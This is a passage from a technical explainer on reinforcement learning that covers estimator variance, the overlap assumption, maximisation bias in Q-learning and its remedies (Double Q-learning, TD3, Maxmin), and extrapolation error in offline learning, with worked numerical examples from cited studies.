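B's estimate comes entirely from a single click, and the greedy rule switches the site to an advertisement that is half as good. If two visitors had seen B and both had clicked, its estimate would be 200%.

Across many sets of 100 visitors, B's estimated click rate is 0% about 95% of the time and 100% or more the other 5%. The estimate is unbiased because it averages exactly 5%, B's true click rate, but the greedy rule picks B only when the estimate is at least 20 times too high. If the site instead showed A half the time and split the other half equally among 50 advertisements like B, the chance that at least one of them got a click would rise from about 5% to about 92%, and the greedy rule would pick one that did.

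The standard deviation of the estimate is about 3 points for A and 22 points for B. When the propensity e is small, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/√(eT). This is the square-root law again, because eT is the expected number of times the action appears in the data.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that the variance has no upper limit as propensities approach zero, and that it can differ greatly between policies. The estimate is stable for a policy similar to the behaviour policy but erratic for one that favours rarely tried actions. Clipping, a common remedy, reduces the variance by capping the weights, but it also makes the estimate too low. With a cap of 10, one click on B would add 10 points instead of 100, and B's estimate would average 0.5% instead of 5%.

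Swaminathan and Joachims also found that results can depend on whether the outcomes are gains or losses. A policy that would never have taken any of the recorded actions gets an estimate of zero, because no records match it. Zero is the worst possible score when outcomes are gains, such as clicks, but the best when they are losses, such as complaints. With losses, the learner will therefore prefer a policy for which it has no evidence. They rescale the outcomes so that an unmatched policy gets the worst score.

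Another refinement predicts each outcome with a statistical model and applies the weight only to the prediction error. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimator of this kind. Good predictions make the errors smaller, but the weights are still large when propensities are small.

### The uniform overlap assumption

Theorists in statistics and economics have usually avoided this problem by assuming that no action is tried too rarely. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) states the standard condition, uniform overlap, which requires some η > 0 such that the behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least η for every kind of individual. This caps the weights at 1/η and so limits how badly the data can overrate any policy, which is what the second part of the regret bound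 requires.

Jin and colleagues quote a 2018 result by Kitagawa and Tetenov that bounds the greedy rule's regret by a term of order √(d/(ηT)), where d measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is and T is the number of observations. If the smallest propensity falls from 10% to 0.1%, the same guarantee needs 100 times as much data, even if only bad actions have such low propensities. Assuming that every propensity is at least η therefore helps little unless ηT is large. The website with two advertisements satisfies this assumption with η = 0.01, but with 100 visitors, B is shown only once on average.

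A simulation in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) varied only the behaviour policy. Every method tested did worse as the smallest propensity fell, including inverse-propensity weighting, outcome prediction and a combination of the two.

Uniform overlap is often hard to defend. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that practical problems commonly violate it when the set of candidate policies is rich, because together those policies may choose almost any action for almost anyone. In medicine, uniform overlap would require doctors to occasionally give every treatment to every kind of patient, including treatments they consider dangerous.

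Analysts usually deal with confounding by adjusting for as many patient characteristics as possible, but this makes overlap worse. The more the records include of what the doctor knew, the easier it is to predict the doctor's decision. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) quantifies this for a choice between treatment and no treatment. If both options have a probability of at least η for every patient, no method can guess from the recorded characteristics which one a patient received with accuracy above 1 − η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 90%, so the assumption fails if a computer can guess correctly 97% of the time. The paper also shows that, unless the characteristics are highly correlated, the assumption requires the average difference between treated and untreated patients to shrink towards zero as the number of characteristics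 grows, and real hospital records are unlikely to be that balanced.

An analyst can avoid some of this by assuming that treatment depends on only a few of the characteristics, but that assumption may also be wrong.

### When the data collector is learning too

Randomised experiments can guarantee overlap, because the experimenter sets the propensities. Many websites and some clinical trials instead collect data adaptively, using the actions that seem to work best more and more often. This gives visitors or patients better results during the experiment, but it reduces the propensities of the other actions, often towards zero.

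Zhan and colleagues worked out how much this can hurt. Let g_t be a lower limit on every action's propensity at step t. They prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can have an average regret below the order of √(d/(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)). The sum in the denominator is the expected number of trials that even the least favoured action is sure to get. Suppose a site guarantees each advertisement a 10% chance with the first visitor and then lowers that minimum in one of these ways:

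| Minimum propensity for visitor t | Guaranteed trials, 1 million visitors | Guaranteed trials, 100 million visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10%/√t | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10%/t | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10%/t² | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the minimum falls faster than 1/t, the sum levels off, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

Zhan and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on an action's low propensity as evidence that the action is bad. The system that collected the data may have used a wrong model and stopped choosing the best action early on. And the records often include only the propensity of the action taken, so the analyst can't see which other actions the system had stopped choosing.

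The worst case is not inevitable, because the system may try good actions more often than the lower limit requires. Jin and colleagues show that a pessimistic learner needs good overlap only for the best policy, which adaptive collection often provides. The greedy rule can perform poorly even then. In one of their simulations, the data came from Thompson sampling, an adaptive method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. The method used the right kind of model and concentrated on the best actions. Yet with a minimum propensity proportional to 1/√T, the greedy learner's policy got worse as the dataset grew.

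In a related simulation with preset propensities, the greedy learner performed poorly when the propensities of inferior actions fell at a moderate rate and better when they fell faster. Jin and colleagues explain that with the faster decline, inferior actions hardly appeared in the data, so they had few chances to produce a lucky result. When the inferior actions had a small fixed propensity and the dataset was large, some did appear by chance, and the large errors returned.

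## How does the error build up in Q-learning?

In the examples so far, a learner estimates values from recorded outcomes and takes the highest estimate once, at the end. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, takes a maximum over its own estimates at every update. It then uses that maximum to compute other estimates, so one overestimate can cause others.

### The maximum inside the target

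Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. The quantity r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards it. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way.

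Ideally, the target would contain the true value of the best action in s′. Nobody knows that value, so the algorithm uses its highest estimate for any action in s′ instead. By Smith and Winkler's argument, that makes the target too high on average even when every estimate is unbiased, an error called maximisation bias.

Taking the maximum means finding the action a* with the highest estimate in s′, then using that same estimate, Q(s′, a*), as the action's value. If an action is selected because its estimate is too high by chance, its valuation is therefore too high as well. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), which deals with problems that have many discrete actions, identifies this coupling of selection and valuation as the root cause of the bias.

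### How an inflated value spreads

Bootstrapping (unrelated to the parametric bootstrap) means updating one value estimate towards a target built from others. It lets the algorithm learn from single steps without waiting for the final outcome, but it also carries errors back to earlier states.

Suppose a patient's condition on Wednesday allows two doses. The usual dose is worth 60 points, and its estimate is accurate. The other dose is worth 40, but its estimate is 100 because the only patient who received it did very well. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no reward before the end, the target for the Tuesday action that leads to this state is 0.95 × 100 = 95, when it should be 0.95 × 60 = 57. Monday's target then becomes about 90 instead of 54.

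Even if thousands of patients had received Tuesday's treatment, the estimate of its value would still be 38 points too high, because the error comes from one rarely tried dose on Wednesday. With bootstrapping, then, a good estimate of an action's value requires good coverage of the later actions as well as the action itself.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give a formula for the accumulation. Let δ be the error that remains in each estimate after training, so that

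Q(s, a) = r + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′)) − δ

Substituting the same equation for Q(s′, a′), and repeating this indefinitely, gives

Q(s, a) = average of [(r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …]

The estimate therefore includes the discounted sum of the later errors. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to 100, so an error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step shifts the estimate by 10. Random errors would partly cancel, but taking the maximum over actions tends to push them all upwards.

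### How large can the inflation get?

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much a single target is inflated. They assumed that all m actions in the next state have the same true value, and that the errors in the estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −e and e.

On average, m random points divide an interval of length 2e into m + 1 equal gaps. The highest point is one gap below the top, so the average of the largest error is

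e − 2e/(m + 1) = e × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The Q-learning target uses the highest estimated action value in the next state, which tends to be too high when the estimates contain random errors. If it is too high by c on average, the target is too high by γc, where γ is the discount factor. For example, with 10 equally good actions, errors spread uniformly between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.99, the target is too high by an average of 0.99 × 9/11, or 0.81.

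If the next state's values are already too high by b, the current state's value will be too high by γ(b + c). Starting from zero, the error grows to 0.81 after one step back, 1.61 after two, 7.7 after ten and 51 after a hundred. It approaches a limit of γc/(1 − γ), which is 81. That is a very large error if rewards are at most 1 per step, because no true value can then exceed 100.

The figure is also idealised, since it requires ten equally good actions in every state, a path that never ends, and fresh errors that never shrink as data accumulate. Thrun and Schwartz present γc as the maximum average inflation of a single target under their error model. They expected the inflation to be near this maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to similar places, and near zero in board games, where few moves are good.

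An inflation of 81 in every state would leave the policy unchanged, because the order of the actions would be the same. Thrun and Schwartz therefore looked at a task where the inflation does change the order. The learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that, so the correct values fall with distance from the goal, from 1 to γ to γ² and so on. Each step back from the goal still multiplies the value by γ, but inflation also adds γc. If γ(1 + c) is greater than 1, values rise with distance, so moving away from the goal looks better than moving closer. With five actions and e = 0.1, this happens at any discount factor above 0.9375.

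That case assumes the full overestimate at every step, but a single overestimate can be enough to make Q-learning fail. Far from the goal, neighbouring states have nearly equal values, so a small error can reverse their order. Suppose there are five actions, and all the values along a 60-step path are correct except the first. Thrun and Schwartz show that no discount factor then works unless the errors are below 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the final reward.

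They tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, again with five actions. Their best method learned well at moderate discount factors and failed completely at 0.98 and above. With one of the weaker methods, learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. The experiment broke several of the theory's assumptions, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact thresholds.

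### Any source of error will do

Thrun and Schwartz attributed the errors to function approximation, the use of a neural network or similar model in place of a table. Van Hasselt and colleagues later showed that the source doesn't matter. Suppose all m actions in a state are equally good, their errors add up to zero, and the average squared error is C. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

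√(C/(m − 1))

The proof is short. Let M be the largest error. The errors add up to zero, so the lowest is at least −(m − 1)M, and every error ε satisfies

(M − ε) × (ε + (m − 1)M) ≥ 0

When we expand this and sum over all the actions, the terms in ε add up to zero. This leaves m(m − 1)M² − mC ≥ 0, which rearranges to the bound.

This result involves no probabilities, so the errors don't have to be independent or even random. With 10 actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least a third, a minimum reached when nine estimates are too high by a third and one is too low by 3. Typical errors produce a much larger overestimate, averaging 1.54 for independent normal errors of the same size. As the number of actions grows, the lower bound shrinks but the typical overestimate increases. For the teams of agents in *QSIM*, the upper bound grows with the square root of the number of agents.

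Van Hasselt and colleagues also produced overestimates without any noise. They fitted a separate curve to each of ten equally good actions, using exact true values at a handful of states and leaving out two neighbouring states for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every known point but were less accurate between them, and the overestimates grew. This is again a problem of thin coverage, since the curves go wrong where there are no data.

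### Roulette, one hundred thousand times

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) has an example in which every action gets plenty of data. A gambler can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away for a reward of zero. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and returns the gambler to the same choice, so the best policy is to walk away at once. The discount factor is 0.95.

After 100,000 updates of every action, with a step size of 1/n at the nth update, Q-learning valued all of the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67. Their true value is about minus 5 cents. The estimates differ by only 4 cents, so most of the random error has averaged out, and the $22 is left over from earlier targets. Bootstrapping makes this error shrink very slowly. If every bet is valued at about V, the next target is about 0.95V, and the nth update reduces V by a fraction of only 0.05/n. At that rate, halving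 the error takes about a million times as many updates. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60, which is still far too high.

The overestimate eventually disappears, because Q-learning with a table converges to the right values if it keeps trying every action and its step sizes shrink suitably. But Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, plain Q-learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as the best possible method, and they attribute the difference to overestimation. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 times as much data.

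Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate limits on how quickly positive and negative errors die out. The limit for positive errors is looser because the maximum can select and amplify them. Both are upper limits on the error, so positive errors need not die out more slowly in a particular run.

### Overestimation in Atari games

For years it was unclear whether this error mattered outside small examples. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on DQN (deep Q-network), a Google DeepMind system that had recently reached human-level scores on many Atari games. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the last four screen images and outputs a value for each action. It takes the values for its targets from an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it refreshes only every 10,000 steps so that the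 targets don't shift constantly.

The setting should have suited Q-learning, since the games were deterministic and the network was flexible. The researchers trained DQN on 200 million frames of each game. At intervals during training, they averaged its value estimates over 125,000 steps of play. They then ran the best policy it had learned and calculated the discounted rewards it earned. Without bias, the final estimates would have matched those rewards.

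DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they rose so steeply that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale, and DQN's scores fell as the overestimation began. In Pong, though, DQN played optimally despite slightly inflated values.

Q-learning with neural networks can be unstable for reasons other than overestimation, so the falling scores and rising estimates could have had a common cause. Testing whether the rising estimates lowered the scores required a version of DQN that differed only in how it calculated the target.

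### One estimate selects, another evaluates

Van Hasselt's 2010 remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B. After each step it does the following:

1. Choose at random which table to update. Suppose it is A.
2. Find the action a* that has the highest estimate in the next state according to A.
3. Look up the value of a* in B.
4. Move A's estimate for the original action towards r + γ × Q_B(s′, a*).

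The tables swap roles when B is updated. Each experience updates only one table, so lucky outcomes that make an action look good in A are unlikely to have affected B as well.

The method can underestimate because a* may not be the best action. Suppose the hospital whose treatments truly cure 70% and 50% of patients splits its records in half. If the worse treatment looks better in the first half one time in five, the second half's estimate of the chosen treatment averages 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%. That is 4 points below the best treatment's true value of 70%, and this gap equals the average regret of the choice. If the treatments were equally good, the regret would be zero and the estimate would be unbiased.

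On the roulette problem, Double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning and did not significantly underestimate the values. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, it found much better policies, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's. Its errors apparently distorted the ranking of the actions less.

Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, describe other drawbacks of the method. It has to store a second table, and it learns more slowly when rewards have little noise, because each table gets only half the updates. Their alternative uses a single table and selects the action by comparing the table's current and previous values. In a simplified setting, they prove that the resulting bias lies between those of the single and double estimates, and that some setting of a tuning parameter removes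 it, but nobody knows the right setting in advance.

Double DQN applies the idea to neural networks with almost no extra computation. DQN already has two networks, the current one and an older copy of it, so Double DQN selects the action with the current network and evaluates it with the copy. Van Hasselt and colleagues left everything else unchanged, including settings they had not tuned for the new method. Learning became much more stable in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, which is good evidence that overestimation had been making it unstable in those games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

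However, Double DQN did worse than DQN in 18 of the 49 games, according to the paper's table of scores. In Centipede, DQN reached 63% of the human level, while Double DQN reached 21%.

### Overestimation persists in Double DQN

The older copy is a poor check on the current network because it shares most of the same errors. As a result, Double DQN still overestimates action values. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) tested it on 57 Atari games and found overestimation in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

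Deep Double Q-learning is closer than Double DQN to the original 2010 Double Q-learning. It trains two sets of action values on separate batches of experience, and each set uses the other to evaluate the action it chooses. It scored higher than Double DQN in 47 of the 57 games and overestimated less in 42. Each set was updated once every eight steps of play, half as often as in Double DQN. To check whether the slower updates fully explained the lower overestimation, the researchers doubled the update rate in 11 games. Overestimation was still lower than in Double DQN.

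They also varied how much of the network the two sets of values shared. The last column gives the improvement over Double DQN in the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all the scores:

| What the two sets of values share | Typical bias | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers | Overestimates, but less than Double DQN | 31% |
| Only the layers that process the image | Smaller, often an underestimate | 32% |
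| Nothing | Lowest, often an underestimate | 23% |

More separation between the networks always lowered the value estimates, but it didn't always improve play. When the researchers also gave two fully separate networks separate stores of experience, the estimates fell further and performance was poor. Each network then had less to learn from, so its errors may have been larger, though independent of the other's.

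### The lower of two critics

A robot that can apply any amount of force to its joints has infinitely many actions, so a program can't list them all and pick the one with the highest estimated value. Actor-critic methods instead train two networks: a critic that estimates action values and an actor that outputs an action. Training adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, so it still maximises the estimate, but gradually.

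Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this can also cause overestimation. Compare two small adjustments to the actor, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values, which nobody has in practice. The first gives a policy P and the second a policy T. If the critic doesn't underestimate T on average, then

critic's value of P ≥ critic's value of T ≥ true value of T ≥ true value of P

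The first inequality holds because P is the adjustment that raises the critic's value most, and the last holds because T is the adjustment that raises the true value most. The critic therefore overestimates the value of P or, at best, estimates it correctly. Each overestimate may be tiny, but it can start a feedback loop in which the critic overrates an action, the actor moves towards it, and the critic's next targets include the inflated value.

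One experiment on a simulated hopping robot tested the critic's bootstrapping with and without an actor learning from it. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates settled at similar values however quickly its targets changed, so bootstrapping alone was not enough to make them diverge in this test. When the actor was learning at the same time, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge.

Double DQN's remedy did little here. An actor changes slowly, so the current critic and its older copy remain nearly identical. Fujimoto and colleagues instead trained two critics and used the lower of their two values in the target:

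r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

This is the central part of their algorithm, TD3. Unlike in Double Q-learning, both critics learn from the same data and the same target.

Taking the minimum can easily give an underestimate. If two critics have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate for any fixed action averages 0.56 below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the actor avoids undervalued actions and so doesn't spread their errors. The minimum falls further below the true value where the critics are noisier. With a standard deviation of 10, it averages 5.6 below, so the method partly penalises uncertain actions without measuring the uncertainty.

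They tested TD3 on simulated robots, changing one part at a time. These are average returns over ten runs:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning's target instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN's target instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

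Taking the minimum helped greatly with three of the robots, most of all Ant. It made no useful difference with HalfCheetah, where the highest score came from the Double DQN target, which had done little to reduce overestimation in other tests.

### Choosing the amount of bias

*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) made the amount of correction adjustable. Its algorithm keeps N estimates of each action's value and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. With N = 1, it is ordinary Q-learning.

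Under Thrun and Schwartz's assumptions, the bias in the target is

γe × (1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × m/(m + 1/N)

For N = 1, the product t is 1/(m + 1), which gives the 1993 result. For the earlier example, with 10 actions, e = 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Number of estimates, N | Bias in each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.81 |
| 2 | +0.45 |
| 3 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
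| 8 | −0.40 |

As N grows, the bias approaches −0.99, because the lowest of many estimates nearly always has an error close to −e. These figures are for errors of a fixed size. Dividing the same data among more estimates makes each one noisier, which increases the size of the bias but doesn't change its sign.

Four estimates are the right number only when a state has ten equally good actions. With two equally good actions, even two estimates give a slight underestimate. If one action is so much better than the others that errors can't change the choice, ordinary Q-learning has no maximisation bias in that state, and using more than one estimate makes the target too low. A real problem contains states of all these kinds, so no single number of estimates, N, can remove the bias everywhere. Lan and colleagues chose N by trying several values.

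### When overestimation helps

An overestimate can be useful if it makes the learner try something worth trying. Lan and colleagues built a small problem to show this. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with eight actions, whose rewards are very noisy but have the same average. The noise makes Q-learning overestimate the value of going left.

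When the average reward on the left was +0.1, the overestimate favored the better action, and Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Double Q-learning undervalued the left side so much that it settled on a worse policy. When the average was −0.1, every method eventually found the best policy, but Double Q-learning was the fastest. The same bias therefore helped or hurt depending on whether the noisy actions were worth taking, which isn't known before learning.

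Deliberate caution carries the opposite risk. In *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) warn that too large a penalty for uncertainty can make a good but unfamiliar action look worse than a familiar one, so the learner never tries it. Their numerical example doesn't show this, however. The familiar action is worth 1 and the unfamiliar one 2, and the adjusted scores of 1.0 and 1.6 keep them in the right order. With their figures, reversing the order would take a penalty above 1.1 on the unfamiliar action, and they use 0.5. The warning is still sound, and Double Q-learning's failure in Lan and colleagues' problem is an example of this risk.

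Maximisation bias is still a poor substitute for a proper exploration bonus, which would have shrunk to very little after 100,000 updates of each roulette bet. Any benefit from the bias also depends on the learner acting on its overestimates and seeing the results. Van Hasselt notes that the usual way of exploring, which mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, favours Q-learning because it tries overvalued actions more often, which brings their estimates down. A learner with a fixed dataset can't correct its overestimates this way because it can't try the actions.

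## Why is the error worse when the learner cannot try its actions?

A learner that can act corrects its overestimates by trying the actions it overrates, as the hospital would by giving treatment B to 100 more patients. An offline learner has only the original four recoveries, so its estimate for B will stay at 100% however many times it goes over them.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) point out in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a learner corrects overestimates by taking the action with the highest estimate, and underestimates by exploring. An offline learner can do neither, but its overestimates do more damage than its underestimates because they determine which actions it chooses.

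### Three causes of extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) studied extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. This is error in the estimated value of state-action pairs that are missing or rare in the data. They attribute it to three related causes: absent data, model bias and training mismatch. The error enters Q-learning through the target. The next state s′ comes from the data, but the learned policy chooses the next action a′, and the data may contain no example of a′ in s′.

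When the records contain no examples of an action, its estimated value doesn't depend on what the action would achieve. If the program stores its values in a table, an untried action keeps its starting value. If the table starts at zero and every real reward is negative, the untried actions will look best. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for an altered problem. In that problem, each transition happens as often as it did in the records, and any unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its starting value.

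Model bias comes from having too few records of what an action leads to. Suppose a treatment leaves half of patients stable and half unstable, but three of the four recorded patients ended up stable. Q-learning averages over the records, so it treats the chance as 75%. For problems with a finite number of states, Fujimoto and colleagues give a formula for how such errors add up. Written as estimate minus truth, the error for an action is

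sum over s′ of [P_data(s′) − P_true(s′)] × [r + γ × estimated value of s′] + γ × sum over s′ of P_true(s′) × error in s′

Suppose the estimated value is 80 for stable patients, which is correct, and 40 for unstable patients, whose true value is 30. With γ = 0.95 and no immediate reward, the first sum is 0.25 × 0.95 × (80 − 40) = 9.5 and the second is 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.75. The treatment's estimated value is therefore 14.25 points too high, and a third of that comes from overestimating the value of a later state.

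Training mismatch can occur even when data are plentiful. A neural network can't fit every record perfectly, and training minimises its average squared error, which depends mostly on common actions. An error of 10 points on a dose that makes up 1% of the records adds about as much to that average as an error of 1 point on the other 99%. If the learned policy always gives the rare dose, only the 10-point error matters. Giving more weight to records that match the learned policy helps only if such records exist.

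Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, tested this in small problems such as grid mazes. The program had access to every possible transition, and the experiments varied only how often it trained on each one. Training on a broad distribution of transitions gave the best policies, while training on the transitions that an optimal policy would produce gave poor ones.

### What value does a network give an action it has never seen?

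A table stores a separate value for each action, but a network computes all its values with shared weights. The network therefore produces an estimate for any action, however far from the data, and training on the recorded actions also changes the estimates for all the others.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Outside the range of the training data, these networks' predictions quickly become straight lines along any direction from the origin. The paper proves this for networks with two layers. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, also diverged on both sides of its training data.

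Suppose the true value of a dose d is 12d − d², which peaks at 36 for a dose of 6, and the records contain only doses from 0 to 5. At a dose of 5, the value is 35 and still rising by 2 per unit. A network that extrapolates in a straight line from there will estimate the value of a dose of 10 as 45, but its true value is 20. If 10 is the highest dose allowed, the greedy rule picks it.

In another problem, the line might run below the true values, so the network would undervalue the high doses and the greedy rule would not choose them. Extrapolation can err in either direction, but maximisation selects the overestimates, as it does with random noise.

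Bootstrapping can make a small extrapolation error enormous, because raising the value of a recorded action also raises the values of unseen ones. Suppose there is one state, and the only recorded action earns 1 and returns to that state. With γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth 100. Suppose also that the network always values a second, unrecorded action at k times the first, where k is slightly above 1. The target for the recorded action is then 1 + 0.99k times its own current estimate, so the estimate settles at

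1/(1 − 0.99k)

With k = 1.005, that is 198, nearly twice the correct value. With k = 1.02, the estimate grows without limit. This couldn't happen in a table, because the unrecorded action's value would stay where it started.

Extrapolation can also ruin a policy without any noise or neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, A and B, in which the only reward is 1 for taking A in the first state. The best policy takes A there, which leads to the second state, and then takes B to return. The data contain exactly these two steps. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value by averaging over records of that action in similar states. With one record of each action, it has to give each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, the values are 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B, so the learned policy takes A in both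 states, although A earns nothing in the second.

### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training offline agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, the actor-critic method on which TD3 is based. In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected data and another learned from it, acting only when the researchers measured its performance. They ran each experiment five times.

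| Experiment | Data for the offline agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps from the first agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions | Worse than the first agent, with unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The same records as the first agent, while both trained for 1 million steps | Worse than the first agent in every run, with diverging value estimates |
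| Imitation | 1 million steps from an agent that had finished training | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging value estimates |

Expert data also led to a poor policy in Buckman and colleagues' grid test. The records contained little about what happens after actions the expert would not have taken, so nothing kept the estimates for those actions low, and the offline agent soon started choosing them. More expert data may not help. Kumar trained SAC, another actor-critic method, on between 1,000 and 1 million expert steps with the HalfCheetah robot. Even with a million steps, SAC's returns were negative while its value estimates were large and positive.

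The concurrent experiment is the best evidence that feedback matters. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same records, so neither the amount of data nor its general quality can explain why only one did badly. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the result went into the shared records. The other agent overrated different actions, and the records contained much less information about those. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable throughout.

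### Identical data, but only one agent acts

Ostrovski and colleagues used this design, which they call tandem learning, to separate the possible causes. Their inspiration was a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

The 2021 study paired Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. Both agents in a pair trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but they started with different random weights, and only the active agent's actions produced the data. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. The two networks' values were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took but differed more for the others. After 100 million steps, the networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than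 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew as training continued.

Bootstrapping seemed a likely cause of the passive agent's poor play, so the researchers gave that agent targets computed entirely by the active agent's networks. Its values were then no higher than the active agent's, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping had amplified the overestimates, but it was not the main cause of the poor play.

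In a stricter test, researchers copied a successful agent's network, froze the original, and trained the copy on new data that the original kept generating. Although the copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, its performance fell rapidly in most of the games tested. Performance collapsed even when the researchers removed the maximum and bootstrapping from training and fitted the network to the total rewards that followed each recorded action. The network predicted those rewards well, but its estimates for rarely taken actions were poor, and some were too high. Because the policy still chose the action with the highest estimate, a few of these overestimates were enough to ruin it.

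Other tests changed the data or the training:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| The active agent takes more random actions | Performs closer to the active agent |
| The game itself randomly repeats the previous action | No substantial effect |
| The passive agent learns from a larger store of past data | Falls behind more slowly |
| The passive agent trains more on the same data | Performs worse |
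| It copies the active network's values for every action | Gap much smaller, closed in some games |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own actions | Gap substantially smaller |
| 50% of its data come from its own actions | Gap disappears |

Random actions help because they add records of alternative actions, which randomness in the game does not. In the copying test, the passive network had the same design as before, but it now had a value to fit for every action, including those the active agent seldom took. Missing information about alternatives therefore seems to explain much of the gap, but not all of it, because a gap remained in some games.

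The role of the network's shape is less clear. The paper's main text reports that wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it, but its appendix reports the opposite. When the passive agent used the active agent's layers and trained only the last one, which is linear, it performed as well as the active agent.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

In ordinary offline Q-learning, distributional shift in actions corrupts the learned values during training, whereas shift in states appears when someone uses the policy. Every state that the program evaluates during training comes from the dataset, so only the action in the target can be unfamiliar. In an unfamiliar state, the network has to extrapolate for every dose, including the usual ones. Ostrovski and colleagues argue that drift into unfamiliar states explains why passive learning fails even without bootstrapping.

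In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the drift in a simple maze. They compared an active agent with two agents that learned from its data, one of which saw the data in the original order. All three had the same data by the end, but only the active agent reached the goal. The median location on its final route had been visited 650 times in the data. For the other two agents, the medians were 54.5 and 37.

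Their agents learned a model of the environment and trained the policy inside it. This blurs the distinction between the two kinds of shift, because a simulated run can reach states that the data don't contain, so unfamiliar states can corrupt training as well. An offline agent matched the active agent's performance when it could collect its own data whenever its model did badly on the agent's own runs. The extra data came to only about 6% of the dataset, averaged over 31 tasks.

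### When ordinary methods work offline

Not every offline learner fails. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded everything that DQN agents did while learning 60 Atari games, about 50 million steps per agent. They then trained new agents on these records, with no restriction on choosing unfamiliar actions. In the table, random play scores 0% and the fully trained online DQN agent scores 100%.

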